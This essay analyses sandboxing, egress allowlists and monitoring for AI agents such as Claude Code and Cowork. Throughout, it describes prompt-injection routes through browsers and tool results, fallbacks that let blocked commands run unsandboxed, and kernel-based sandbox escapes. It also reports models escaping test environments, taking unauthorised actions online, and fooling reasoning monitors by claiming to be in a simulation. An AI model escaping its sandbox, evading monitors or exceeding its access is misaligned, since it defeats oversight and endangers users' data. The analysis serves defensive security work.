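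Remote tool servers are also a problem because their operators can change them after the user has approved them. A company can read a local server's code and pin its version. Anthropic recommends trying remote servers with fake data first if they are not in its reviewed directory.

Hooks run with the user's full access, and an attacker can supply one in a code repository. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository whose settings file defined a hook, and Claude Code ran the hook at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's configuration.

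Claude Code's sandbox also stops shell commands from writing to the files that define hooks and tool servers. Otherwise, a sandboxed command could add a hook, wait for Claude Code to run it outside the sandbox, and get unrestricted network access. Turning off the sandbox's file restrictions removes this protection, even if the network restrictions stay on.

Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime to cover hooks, local tool servers and WebFetch together. This is the better choice for unattended work. The outer allowlist then has to include the model's API and every service that the tool servers use, which makes it longer than a list for shell commands alone.

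Telemetry bypasses the agent's allowlist by design. For companies that run Claude Desktop with models from other cloud providers, Anthropic distinguishes the company's own firewall, which limits what the device can reach, from `coworkEgressAllowedHosts`, which limits the agent's web-fetch and shell tools. Usage data goes to `api.anthropic.com` from outside the sandbox, so that host needs no entry in the agent's list. Seeing this traffic at the firewall therefore doesn't prove that the agent's allowlist has failed.

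Anthropic says this telemetry contains no prompts or responses, and administrators can turn it off. Even with all optional connections to Anthropic disabled, an installation still downloads components from `downloads.claude.ai` unless the company uses the offline installer. Cowork can also export session records to a server that the company chooses, and the agent's allowlist doesn't apply to this export either. If the company turns on content capture, the records can include prompts and tool results, so the receiving server needs as much protection as the documents the agent works on.

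### Browsing agents

Cowork can control the user's own Chrome browser if the user installs an extension. Pluto Security found that the desktop application sends commands to the extension through a Unix socket on the host, and the extension carries them out in Chrome. The extension can open pages, read their text, fill in forms, take screenshots and run JavaScript in any page the agent has open.

Chrome runs on the host, so the guest's network namespace and proxy don't apply to it. It makes its own connections and uses the host's trusted certificate authorities. The extension puts the agent's tabs in a separate group so that the user can recognise them, but they share the user's browser profile, including login cookies.

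Browser control is in one respect more dangerous than an open network connection in the guest, because the browser holds the user's cookies. A script in the guest that reaches a company's payroll site gets a login page, but an agent controlling Chrome may already be logged in as the user and able to read salaries or change a bank account number.

An attack could also take place entirely in the browser. Suppose a user asks Cowork to summarise customer messages in a web-based help desk, and one message contains instructions to paste the other customers' details into a form on another site. If the agent complies, Chrome sends the form over its ordinary connection. No shell command runs, and the virtual machine's logs contain no record of the upload.

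In Pluto Security's tests, the extension's text extraction tool left out HTML comments and off-screen text, which gives some protection against hidden instructions. But an attacker can write instructions in plain view, and the model also reads text in screenshots. Pluto Security cites Anthropic's internal testing, in which about 1% of prompt injection attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, an agent that encountered 100 of them would have a 63% chance of following at least one. Real attempts aren't independent and most pages contain none, so this calculation only illustrates how the risk grows with repeated attempts.

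Cowork's computer use feature has wider access, because it controls the mouse and keyboard and can operate any application the user approves. In the version that Pluto Security examined, tasks sent from a phone got this access for 30 minutes at a time. The time limit restricts how long an attack can last, but it leaves enough time to send out a file, which takes seconds.

Browser makers can limit the agent inside the browser instead. In December 2025, Google's Chrome security team described a design called Agent Origin Sets for the Gemini agent built into Chrome. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of origins that the agent may read and another on which it may also click and type. A separate gating function decides whether a new origin is relevant to the task. It doesn't receive the content of web pages, so that content can't directly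 influence its decision. If a page contains a frame from an origin outside the sets, Chrome withholds the frame's content from the model.

Origin sets restrict what the model can read and where it can act, but the browser can still load images, scripts and advertisements from other servers, because most web pages would break if it couldn't. A proxy allowlist blocks connections to unlisted servers, so no data reaches them.

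Origin sets can separate reading from acting, which a proxy that tunnels HTTPS can't do. For example, an agent could be allowed to read reviews on one site but buy only on another. Origin sets also change with the task, whereas someone has to edit a proxy's list. This flexibility makes security depend on how well the gating function identifies relevant origins. Permission to act on a site also covers every account there, including an attacker's, just as an allowlist entry does.

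Origin sets in Chrome's own agent don't restrict Cowork, which uses a separate extension. A Cowork user can reduce the risk by installing the extension in a second Chrome profile that isn't logged in to email, banking or company systems. The agent can still visit any site, but it has access to less private data and fewer accounts it could misuse.

### Insecure defaults and fallbacks

Some gaps come from settings rather than from where a tool runs. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and several fallbacks can remove it after someone turns it on. Managed Agents allows unrestricted network access by default.

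| Default or fallback | Result | Setting that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox is off | Commands have the user's ordinary network access | `sandbox.enabled: true` |
| The sandbox can't start | Commands run without it | `sandbox.failIfUnavailable: true` |
| Claude can retry a failed command outside the sandbox | The retried command has no network limits | `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` |
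| The user bypasses permission prompts | Sandboxed commands can reach unlisted hosts | `strictAllowlist` or `allowManagedDomainsOnly` |
| Managed Agents has unrestricted networking | Code can reach any public host | The `limited` networking type, with a short `allowed_hosts` list |
| Built-in tools in Managed Agents run without approval | Nobody reviews a command before it runs | The `always_ask` permission policy |

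On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap and socat. If either is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default, so the same settings file can work on one developer's computer and fail to enable the sandbox on another's. With `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code exits instead. The sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so a company that requires it has to move its Windows users to WSL2 or a container.

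Retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox is riskier because it happens when the sandbox is working. When the proxy refuses a connection, Claude Code passes the name of the blocked host to the model, which may then request to run the same command outside the sandbox. In the ordinary interactive mode the user gets a prompt, in auto mode a classifier decides, and in the mode that bypasses permissions the command runs without either check.

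According to Anthropic, an existing rule that permits every `curl` command also lets Claude retry a `curl` command outside the sandbox without a prompt. The user may have created the rule to avoid having to approve harmless downloads, assuming the sandbox would still limit them.

Turning off unsandboxed retries with `allowUnsandboxedCommands` doesn't stop commands from running unsandboxed when the sandbox fails to start, so administrators also need `failIfUnavailable`. Even with both settings in place, commands that a developer types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox. So do commands that match an entry in `excludedCommands`, a setting for tools that can't work in the sandbox, such as Docker. If an excluded tool runs a script or configuration file in the project folder, Claude can edit that file and then run it with the user's full access.

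Until version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn retries back on even if the user had turned them off. The user's choice now takes precedence. If an administrator disables retries in the organisation's managed settings, Claude Code also ignores any `excludedCommands` entries in a repository's files. Administrators should therefore set all the restrictions in managed settings instead of asking each developer to copy them.

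In April 2026, Pluto Security followed the quickstart instructions for Managed Agents and got an agent with full outbound internet access and all eight built-in tools enabled, none of which required approval. Tools from MCP servers did require approval by default. These settings are convenient for a first experiment with public data, but if a customer adds confidential files and keeps the same settings, no network control limits where the agent can send those files.

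Pluto Security recommends turning off all tools and then enabling the few the job needs. A code-review agent, for example, might need only to read and search files. It also recommends limited networking with package managers turned off. Neither these settings nor the sandbox's restrictions apply to custom tools, which run in the customer's own application. The application has to check each request itself, because a manipulated agent can send it harmful input.

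### Test environments that were open to the internet

An open network can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did in the four security exercises that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Neither company knew the connection was open.

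Anthropic started checking its own runs only after OpenAI disclosed in July that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

That review missed some transcripts from environments with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public IP addresses and had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring about the number of incidents, but the earliest had gone undetected for roughly half a year.

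Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed and that the model's API is the only permitted connection. It also wants prompts to tell the model not to access the internet, rather than say that there is no internet access, as the prompts in these exercises did. The instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open, when a claim of no access would be false and give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

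In a different case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access. The testers needed a way to detect and stop actions outside the exercise's scope, since checking that the network was closed wouldn't have helped.

OpenAI had a filtering failure on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model found a gap in the DNS filtering of a restricted training environment. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

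Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training. OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes containment in sandboxes as the main protection during research. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Because the 35 seconds start with the instruction, a model could still be online for more than 15 minutes if detection took 15 minutes, as it did in September.

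Detecting the two companies' failures requires different tests. A single attempt to reach a public website would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's exercises. OpenAI's filter might have passed that test because its gap was in a less obvious route.

### Checking that the controls work

An operator can test a sandbox by running requests that should fail, along with one that should succeed to check that the network itself is working. If the network is broken, the first requests will fail even if the sandbox wouldn't have blocked them.

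| Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Request to a permitted host | Succeeds | The connection is down, so the other tests show nothing |
| Request to an unlisted host through the proxy | The proxy refuses it | The allowlist isn't working |
| Direct connection to a public IP address | Fails or times out | There is a route around the proxy |
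| Lookup of an unlisted domain name | Fails | DNS may carry data out |
| Connection to the cloud metadata address | Fails or times out | Code may be able to obtain cloud login keys |

Pluto Security's tests of Managed Agents included all of these except the first. It helps to check which error a request returns as well as whether it fails. Managed Agents returned the code `host_not_allowed` for an unlisted host, which shows that the proxy blocked the request.

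The tests have to run where the agent's commands run. For Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the tests, because a command the user types at the `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry a failed test outside the sandbox, the user should decline. Each tool also needs its own test, because a blocked shell command doesn't show whether WebFetch, the browser or a tool server is also blocked.

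Fixed tests find only the gaps that their author thought of, so Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model itself look for weaknesses before an evaluation. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and people supervise it closely. The test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox so that a successful test isn't a real escape.

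OpenAI continually tests the boundaries of its training environment. In August, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) described the company's plans for models that probe the network with simulated attacks. By October, these agents had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The findings support this kind of testing. They also mean that a clean result from one model is weak evidence of what a stronger one could find, so the tests need repeating with each new model.

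During normal use, operators depend on logs. A proxy's log records which hosts the agent requested and which requests the proxy refused. A sudden run of refusals may mean that a program is missing a dependency or that an agent is looking for a way out of the sandbox. Traffic that bypasses the proxy doesn't appear in its log, so operators also need records from a firewall or gateway outside the sandbox. They should investigate any outside connection from the sandbox that didn't go through the proxy.

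Logs are less useful for detecting misuse of a permitted service. Anthropic points out that if a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorised API call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

Monitors that review a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic ran new monitors over the transcripts of its incidents, those that reviewed the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A simpler rule that stops a supposedly offline job whenever it gets a reply from a public address would not depend on the model's actual or stated beliefs.

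Companies often monitor their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which checks running programs for signs of an attack. On a computer running Cowork, the virtual machine appears to this software as one process, and the software can't inspect the programs inside it. In May, Anthropic offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, but acknowledged these weren't a substitute for live monitoring.

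Companies that use Cowork with other cloud providers can now install an EDR sensor inside the virtual machine. Cowork can report at each start whether the installation succeeded, but Anthropic warns against treating this report as proof of protection. A reported success means only that the installation script finished without an error, and code with root access in the virtual machine can send false reports. A missing report doesn't prove that the installation failed, because Claude Desktop discards records when the receiving server is unavailable. An administrator should confirm in the EDR vendor's console that the sensor is still sending data.

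The browser and local tool servers run on the host, where EDR software can monitor them like other programs. It can record that Chrome connected to a site, but it may not be able to distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. Cowork's logs help because they record the agent's tool calls.

Those logs also need protection. Pluto Security found that Cowork stored full transcripts in files that any program on the Mac could read, and that records from child agents remained after the user deleted a session. In Managed Agents, the event log is outside the container, so code in the sandbox can't alter it. However, anyone with permission to delete a session can erase its log. For organisations that may need to investigate an incident, Pluto Security recommends archiving sessions and restricting who can delete them.

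## Whether the three layers protect independently

Pluto Security describes Cowork's egress controls as three independent layers and explains why that matters: "Even if one layer is bypassed, the others should provide independent protection." This is the usual argument for defence in depth, which means putting several safeguards in the way of the same harm. It has three premises:

- Each layer would stop the harm by itself.
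- The layers fail for separate reasons.
- The agent can't alter any of them.

Pluto Security's tests don't check these premises, because its researchers ran their commands with all the controls in place. A failed command shows that the combination works, but not whether one layer alone would have been enough.

Red Hat (2026) ran a more direct test on OpenShell. In its scenario, instructions hidden in a proposed code change tell an agent to send data to an attacker's server. Red Hat ran the upload command itself instead of using a model, which amounts to assuming that the model always obeys. OpenShell still caught the upload. This shows that the network policy can work even when the model offers no resistance, though a single command isn't enough to estimate how often the policy would fail.

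### What each layer stops by itself

Cowork's block on direct access closes every route except the one through the proxy, while interception and the allowlist apply only to traffic that takes that route. Traffic that gets around the block therefore avoids the other two layers as well, and the block does not stop harmful traffic that the proxy lets through.

If the block on direct access fails, a program can connect straight to any server, however good the allowlist is. The block can't stop data from leaving by the approved route if the allowlist permits the wrong host.

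If each of these two controls failed independently in one attempt out of 100, an attacker who had to defeat both would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. But an attacker who can try both routes needs only one control to fail, which would happen about twice in 100 attempts. Operators need both controls because neither makes up for a failure of the other.

Interception provides even less backup, because Cowork decrypts only Anthropic's own traffic. It can't stop an upload to GitHub.

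TLS interception does help with Anthropic's API, where the allowlist is weakest. The allowlist has to permit `api.anthropic.com`, but the intercepting proxy refuses requests that carry someone else's API key, as in the Files API case. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) calls this approach "tailored diversity", in which designers make each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. At its best, this works better than independence, because the other layers stop every attack that gets past one. Tailored diversity describes the protection of Cowork's API traffic better than "independent protection" does.

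Some products have redundant protection. With Codex's network off, for example, either the system call filter or the empty network namespace would stop an ordinary connection on its own.

### Five faults

The table covers shell commands in a local Cowork session, with both proxies inside the guest, as in the January version. The last column shows whether the fault could let an attacker receive data.

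| Fault | Block on direct access | Interception | Allowlist | Can data get out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root access in the guest | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes, to any server |
| Proxy bug that misreads host names | Holds | Holds for Anthropic's API, unless it has the same bug | Fails | Yes, to hosts that the bug lets through |
| Wrong allowlist entry | Holds, unless the entry is a lone asterisk | Doesn't apply to other companies' hosts | Fails for that host | Yes, if the host accepts uploads that the attacker can read |
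| Stolen CA key | Holds | Token check holds, but programs may accept forged certificates | Holds | Not from the theft alone |
| Altered host configuration | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Yes, if the change removes the network limits |

At least one layer still works after a proxy bug, a wrong allowlist entry or the theft of the CA key. The remaining protection is enough to keep data inside the virtual machine after the key theft, but not after the proxy bug or the wrong allowlist entry.

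The published analyses disagree about where the allowlist proxy runs. If the proxy runs on the host and the host drops all other traffic from the guest, the allowlist still works even when the agent has root access in the guest.

In the January version, a single setting could remove two layers, because a lone asterisk in the allowlist turned off bubblewrap as well.

Interception and the allowlist may also share one proxy. Pluto Security's account is unclear. In one passage the intercepting proxy enforces the allowlist for other companies' hosts, and in another a separate egress proxy handles the allowlist. If one program does both jobs, an attacker who takes control of it defeats both layers. A crash is less serious because direct access stays blocked, so the agent only loses its connection.

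The January code had separate proxies, but they still weren't fully independent. The same guest kernel protected both and enforced the network namespace. coworkd ran the intercepting proxy, created its certificate authority and decided whether to start bubblewrap.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Engineers call this kind of fault a common cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as several failures with one shared cause and warn that it can undo the benefit of redundancy. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the Fukushima nuclear disaster as an example. The plant had external power lines, emergency generators and backup batteries, and one tsunami disabled all three.

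People usually justify layering by multiplying the layers' failure rates. If three layers each fail in one attempt out of 100, and their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of attempts, or one in a million. This is also how often data gets out, assuming it can do so only when all three fail.

Suppose a single cause, such as a flaw in the guest's kernel, disables all three layers in one attempt out of 1,000. If each layer still fails once in 100 attempts overall, the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of its failures. The layers' other failures coincide less than once in a million attempts, so they add almost nothing to the total. All three layers therefore fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

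Making the layers' separate faults ten times rarer, or adding a fourth layer that depends on the same kernel, would barely reduce the chance that all the layers fail together. Halving the probability of the shared cause would halve that chance, so most of the effort should go into reducing it.

Dung and Mai (2025) consider the extreme case for AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent. If they always fail under the same conditions, they all fail together one time in ten, which is worse than a single safeguard that fails once in 100.

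Layers can also fail together without sharing a component, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for two intrusion detectors, and the same reasoning applies to two network controls that would each have to fail:

```
P(A and B both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)
```

Here θ_A is the chance that layer A misses a particular attack, and Q_A is its average over all the attacks the system faces. The covariance, cov, measures how much the two layers tend to miss the same attacks. It is zero if the failures are independent and negative if each layer tends to catch the attacks the other misses.

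For example, suppose 90% of attacks are simple, and each of two layers misses 0.1% of them. The other 10% are skilled, and each layer misses 9.1% of those. Each layer then misses 1% of all attacks. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, both miss about one attack in 1,200, and nearly all of those are skilled. Multiplying the two 1% rates would give one in 10,000.

These rates are invented. Some people in security also object to using probabilities here, because attackers choose what they do. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender still doesn't know which attack will come next, and that a rough calculation at least exposes the assumptions behind a claim that a system is secure. They accept that deliberate attacks differ from accidents in one respect, because attackers who find a hole may use it intensively until someone repairs it. So if a first attempt succeeds,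 a rate of one in 1,000 is little help in predicting whether the second will.

Giving the layers to separate developers may not make their failures independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and also found substantial overlap in the failures.

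Cowork's layers do different jobs, so a single programming mistake is less likely to affect all of them. The greater risk is in code they share. Misread host names caused one of sandbox-runtime's two flaws, and the same mistake could affect both proxies if they shared the code that reads those names.

### What the agent can alter

According to Anthropic, only two of the six isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine would still work if the agent gained root access. The assumption that the agent can't alter the layers therefore holds only if the agent never gains root or a network control runs outside the virtual machine.

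Operators can't rely on an agent not trying to escape when it could. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models.

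Simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules and giving it a way to report weaknesses, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A cut of that size would lower a rate of one in three to about one in 75. The tests measured whether a model would use an opening that the researchers had left, so they can't show how often a model would find one in a well-built sandbox. They do show that a weakness can matter without an attacker, because the model may use it to finish its work.

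In July 2026, researchers disclosed two attacks on local Cowork sessions. On Windows, an attacker who could already run code on the host could become root in the guest and remove its network restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). On macOS, code in a session could exploit a Linux kernel flaw to become root in the guest and then read and write files across the host, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*.

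The macOS attack, which the security company Accomplish AI named SharedRoot, is the better test of whether an agent can alter its own controls, because it started inside the guest, where the agent's code runs. Accomplish AI estimated that it affected about 500,000 people who ran local sessions. The researchers demonstrated access to files, but root access would also let an attacker disable any network control that the guest enforced.

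SharedRoot depended on both the kernel flaw and how Cowork shared files. The virtual machine had write access to much more of the host than the connected folder, and only the guest hid the rest. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) considers this the most consequential part of the design. In TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the wider share read-only. Root access in the guest would then expose much less of the host.

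The attack also required several conditions, including local mode and a vulnerable guest kernel. As of 24 July, SOCRadar had found no confirmed use outside the researchers' test. Anthropic didn't issue a direct fix, but the next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoids this route to the user's computer. Users who kept running local sessions remained exposed unless they hardened the virtual machine themselves.

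### Code that already runs on the host

Armadin, the security company that found the Windows attack, reported it to Anthropic on 20 March. Four days later, Anthropic replied that the attack didn't qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

This position is reasonable because someone who can run code as the user can normally read the user's files and send them out over the host's ordinary connection. Removing Cowork's allowlist gives that person no network access they didn't already have. Capsem's *Virtualization Security*, which documents another sandbox for agents, takes the same view of one of Capsem's weaknesses. It treats the guest as the untrusted party and notes that a malicious program on the host already has the same privileges as Capsem.

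Armadin answers that an attacker could gain a hiding place inside the virtual machine, besides access. Virtual machines used to be mainly a tool for developers, but Cowork puts one on the computers of office workers, where security products have difficulty monitoring what happens inside it. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) also presents the problem as one of visibility. Armadin advises companies that don't need Cowork to uninstall Claude Desktop, which also removes the service that manages the virtual machine.

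Two other Cowork flaws that require access to the host did receive CVE numbers:

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-7574, macOS | Code running as the user | Lasting control of the guest, and access to shared folders | A version after 1.2278.0 |
| CVE-2026-44470, Windows | An ordinary account on the computer | A way to gain higher privileges on the host | Version 1.3834.0 |

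The Windows flaw, which INCIBE (2026) rates as high severity, could let an attacker with an ordinary user's privileges gain those reserved for the system.

The macOS flaw is more like the one Armadin reported. According to the US government vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, Cowork didn't verify the contents of the guest's disk image before starting it. Someone who could run code as the user could therefore alter the image, and Cowork would trust it at later starts. The security company Rapid7 lists an upgrade as the fix. These entries show that a flaw can get a CVE number even if exploiting it requires running code on the host, though that doesn't prove Anthropic was wrong about Armadin's report.

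Anthropic is right that Armadin's attack doesn't show an agent breaking out of the guest. But the attack's requirement of code on the host is more likely to be met in Cowork than in a sandbox with no tools outside it, because Cowork's local tool servers run on the host and a manipulated agent might get a badly designed one to run a command there. No source reports this in combination with Armadin's attack, so the possibility is a reason to fix the flaw, not evidence that an agent could have used it.

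SharedRoot is harder to dismiss because it needed no code on the host and, by Capsem's reasoning, came from the untrusted side. According to SOCRadar, Anthropic classified the report as "Informative" and treated the suggested hardening as defence in depth. The term "defence in depth" fits an extra safeguard behind one that still works, but in SharedRoot the restriction to the user's chosen folder had failed.

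### Mature and custom components

In Anthropic's experience, standard hypervisors, system call filters and container software held up, while the components it built around them had flaws. It therefore advises developers to be wary of custom components.

Much of the evidence supports this. The two flaws in sandbox-runtime were in Anthropic's own code, as were the faults that let hooks run before a user had trusted a folder. Armadin's attack went through Anthropic's own service for managing the virtual machine. The Files API case, Anthropic's main example, is less convincing, because a mature proxy with the same allowlist would also have let the upload through.

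SharedRoot, which researchers disclosed two months after Anthropic published its conclusion, makes the comparison less clear because it counts against both kinds of component. A flaw in the Linux kernel, which is among the most heavily tested components in Cowork, gave the agent's code root access in the guest. The decision to share so much of the host, which was specific to Cowork, then let that code reach the user's files.

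Mature software also helps only if its fixes reach the machines that run it. TechRadar reports that developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, more than a month before the disclosure. On 21 July, Ubuntu still listed several versions of its kernel as vulnerable or awaiting work, according to SOCRadar. A company that supplies a guest's disk image has to deliver those updates too.

Hypervisors also fail. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how security researchers used Claude in work that led to an escape from QEMU, the software behind most Linux virtualisation. If AI models make such flaws easier to find, a component's record of withstanding human attackers becomes weaker evidence that it is safe.

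One company's incidents also don't easily support a general rule. People who find a flaw in Anthropic's proxy report it to Anthropic, while flaws in Linux or gVisor go to those projects. Attackers tend to choose the easiest route, so a hypervisor may look dependable partly because they had an easier way out. Anthropic doesn't report how much effort people spent attacking each component. Few other vendors can be compared with Anthropic because of the thin documentation Willison complains about.

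Mature and custom parts are also hard to separate. Cowork's intercepting proxy uses the open-source goproxy library but applies Anthropic's own rules. Seccomp may work perfectly and still allow a dangerous call if a developer's filter permits it. SOCRadar recommends a stricter filter as one defence against SharedRoot, which suggests the mechanism was sound but its configuration too permissive.

Following the advice to use mature components can make controls less independent. Claude Code, Codex and Cowork's guest all use bubblewrap on Linux, so one serious flaw in bubblewrap or the kernel could weaken all three products. Two mature controls inside the same guest also share its kernel, so an operator who wants protection against a flaw in that kernel needs a control outside the guest, such as a host firewall that permits traffic only to a proxy that also runs outside the guest.
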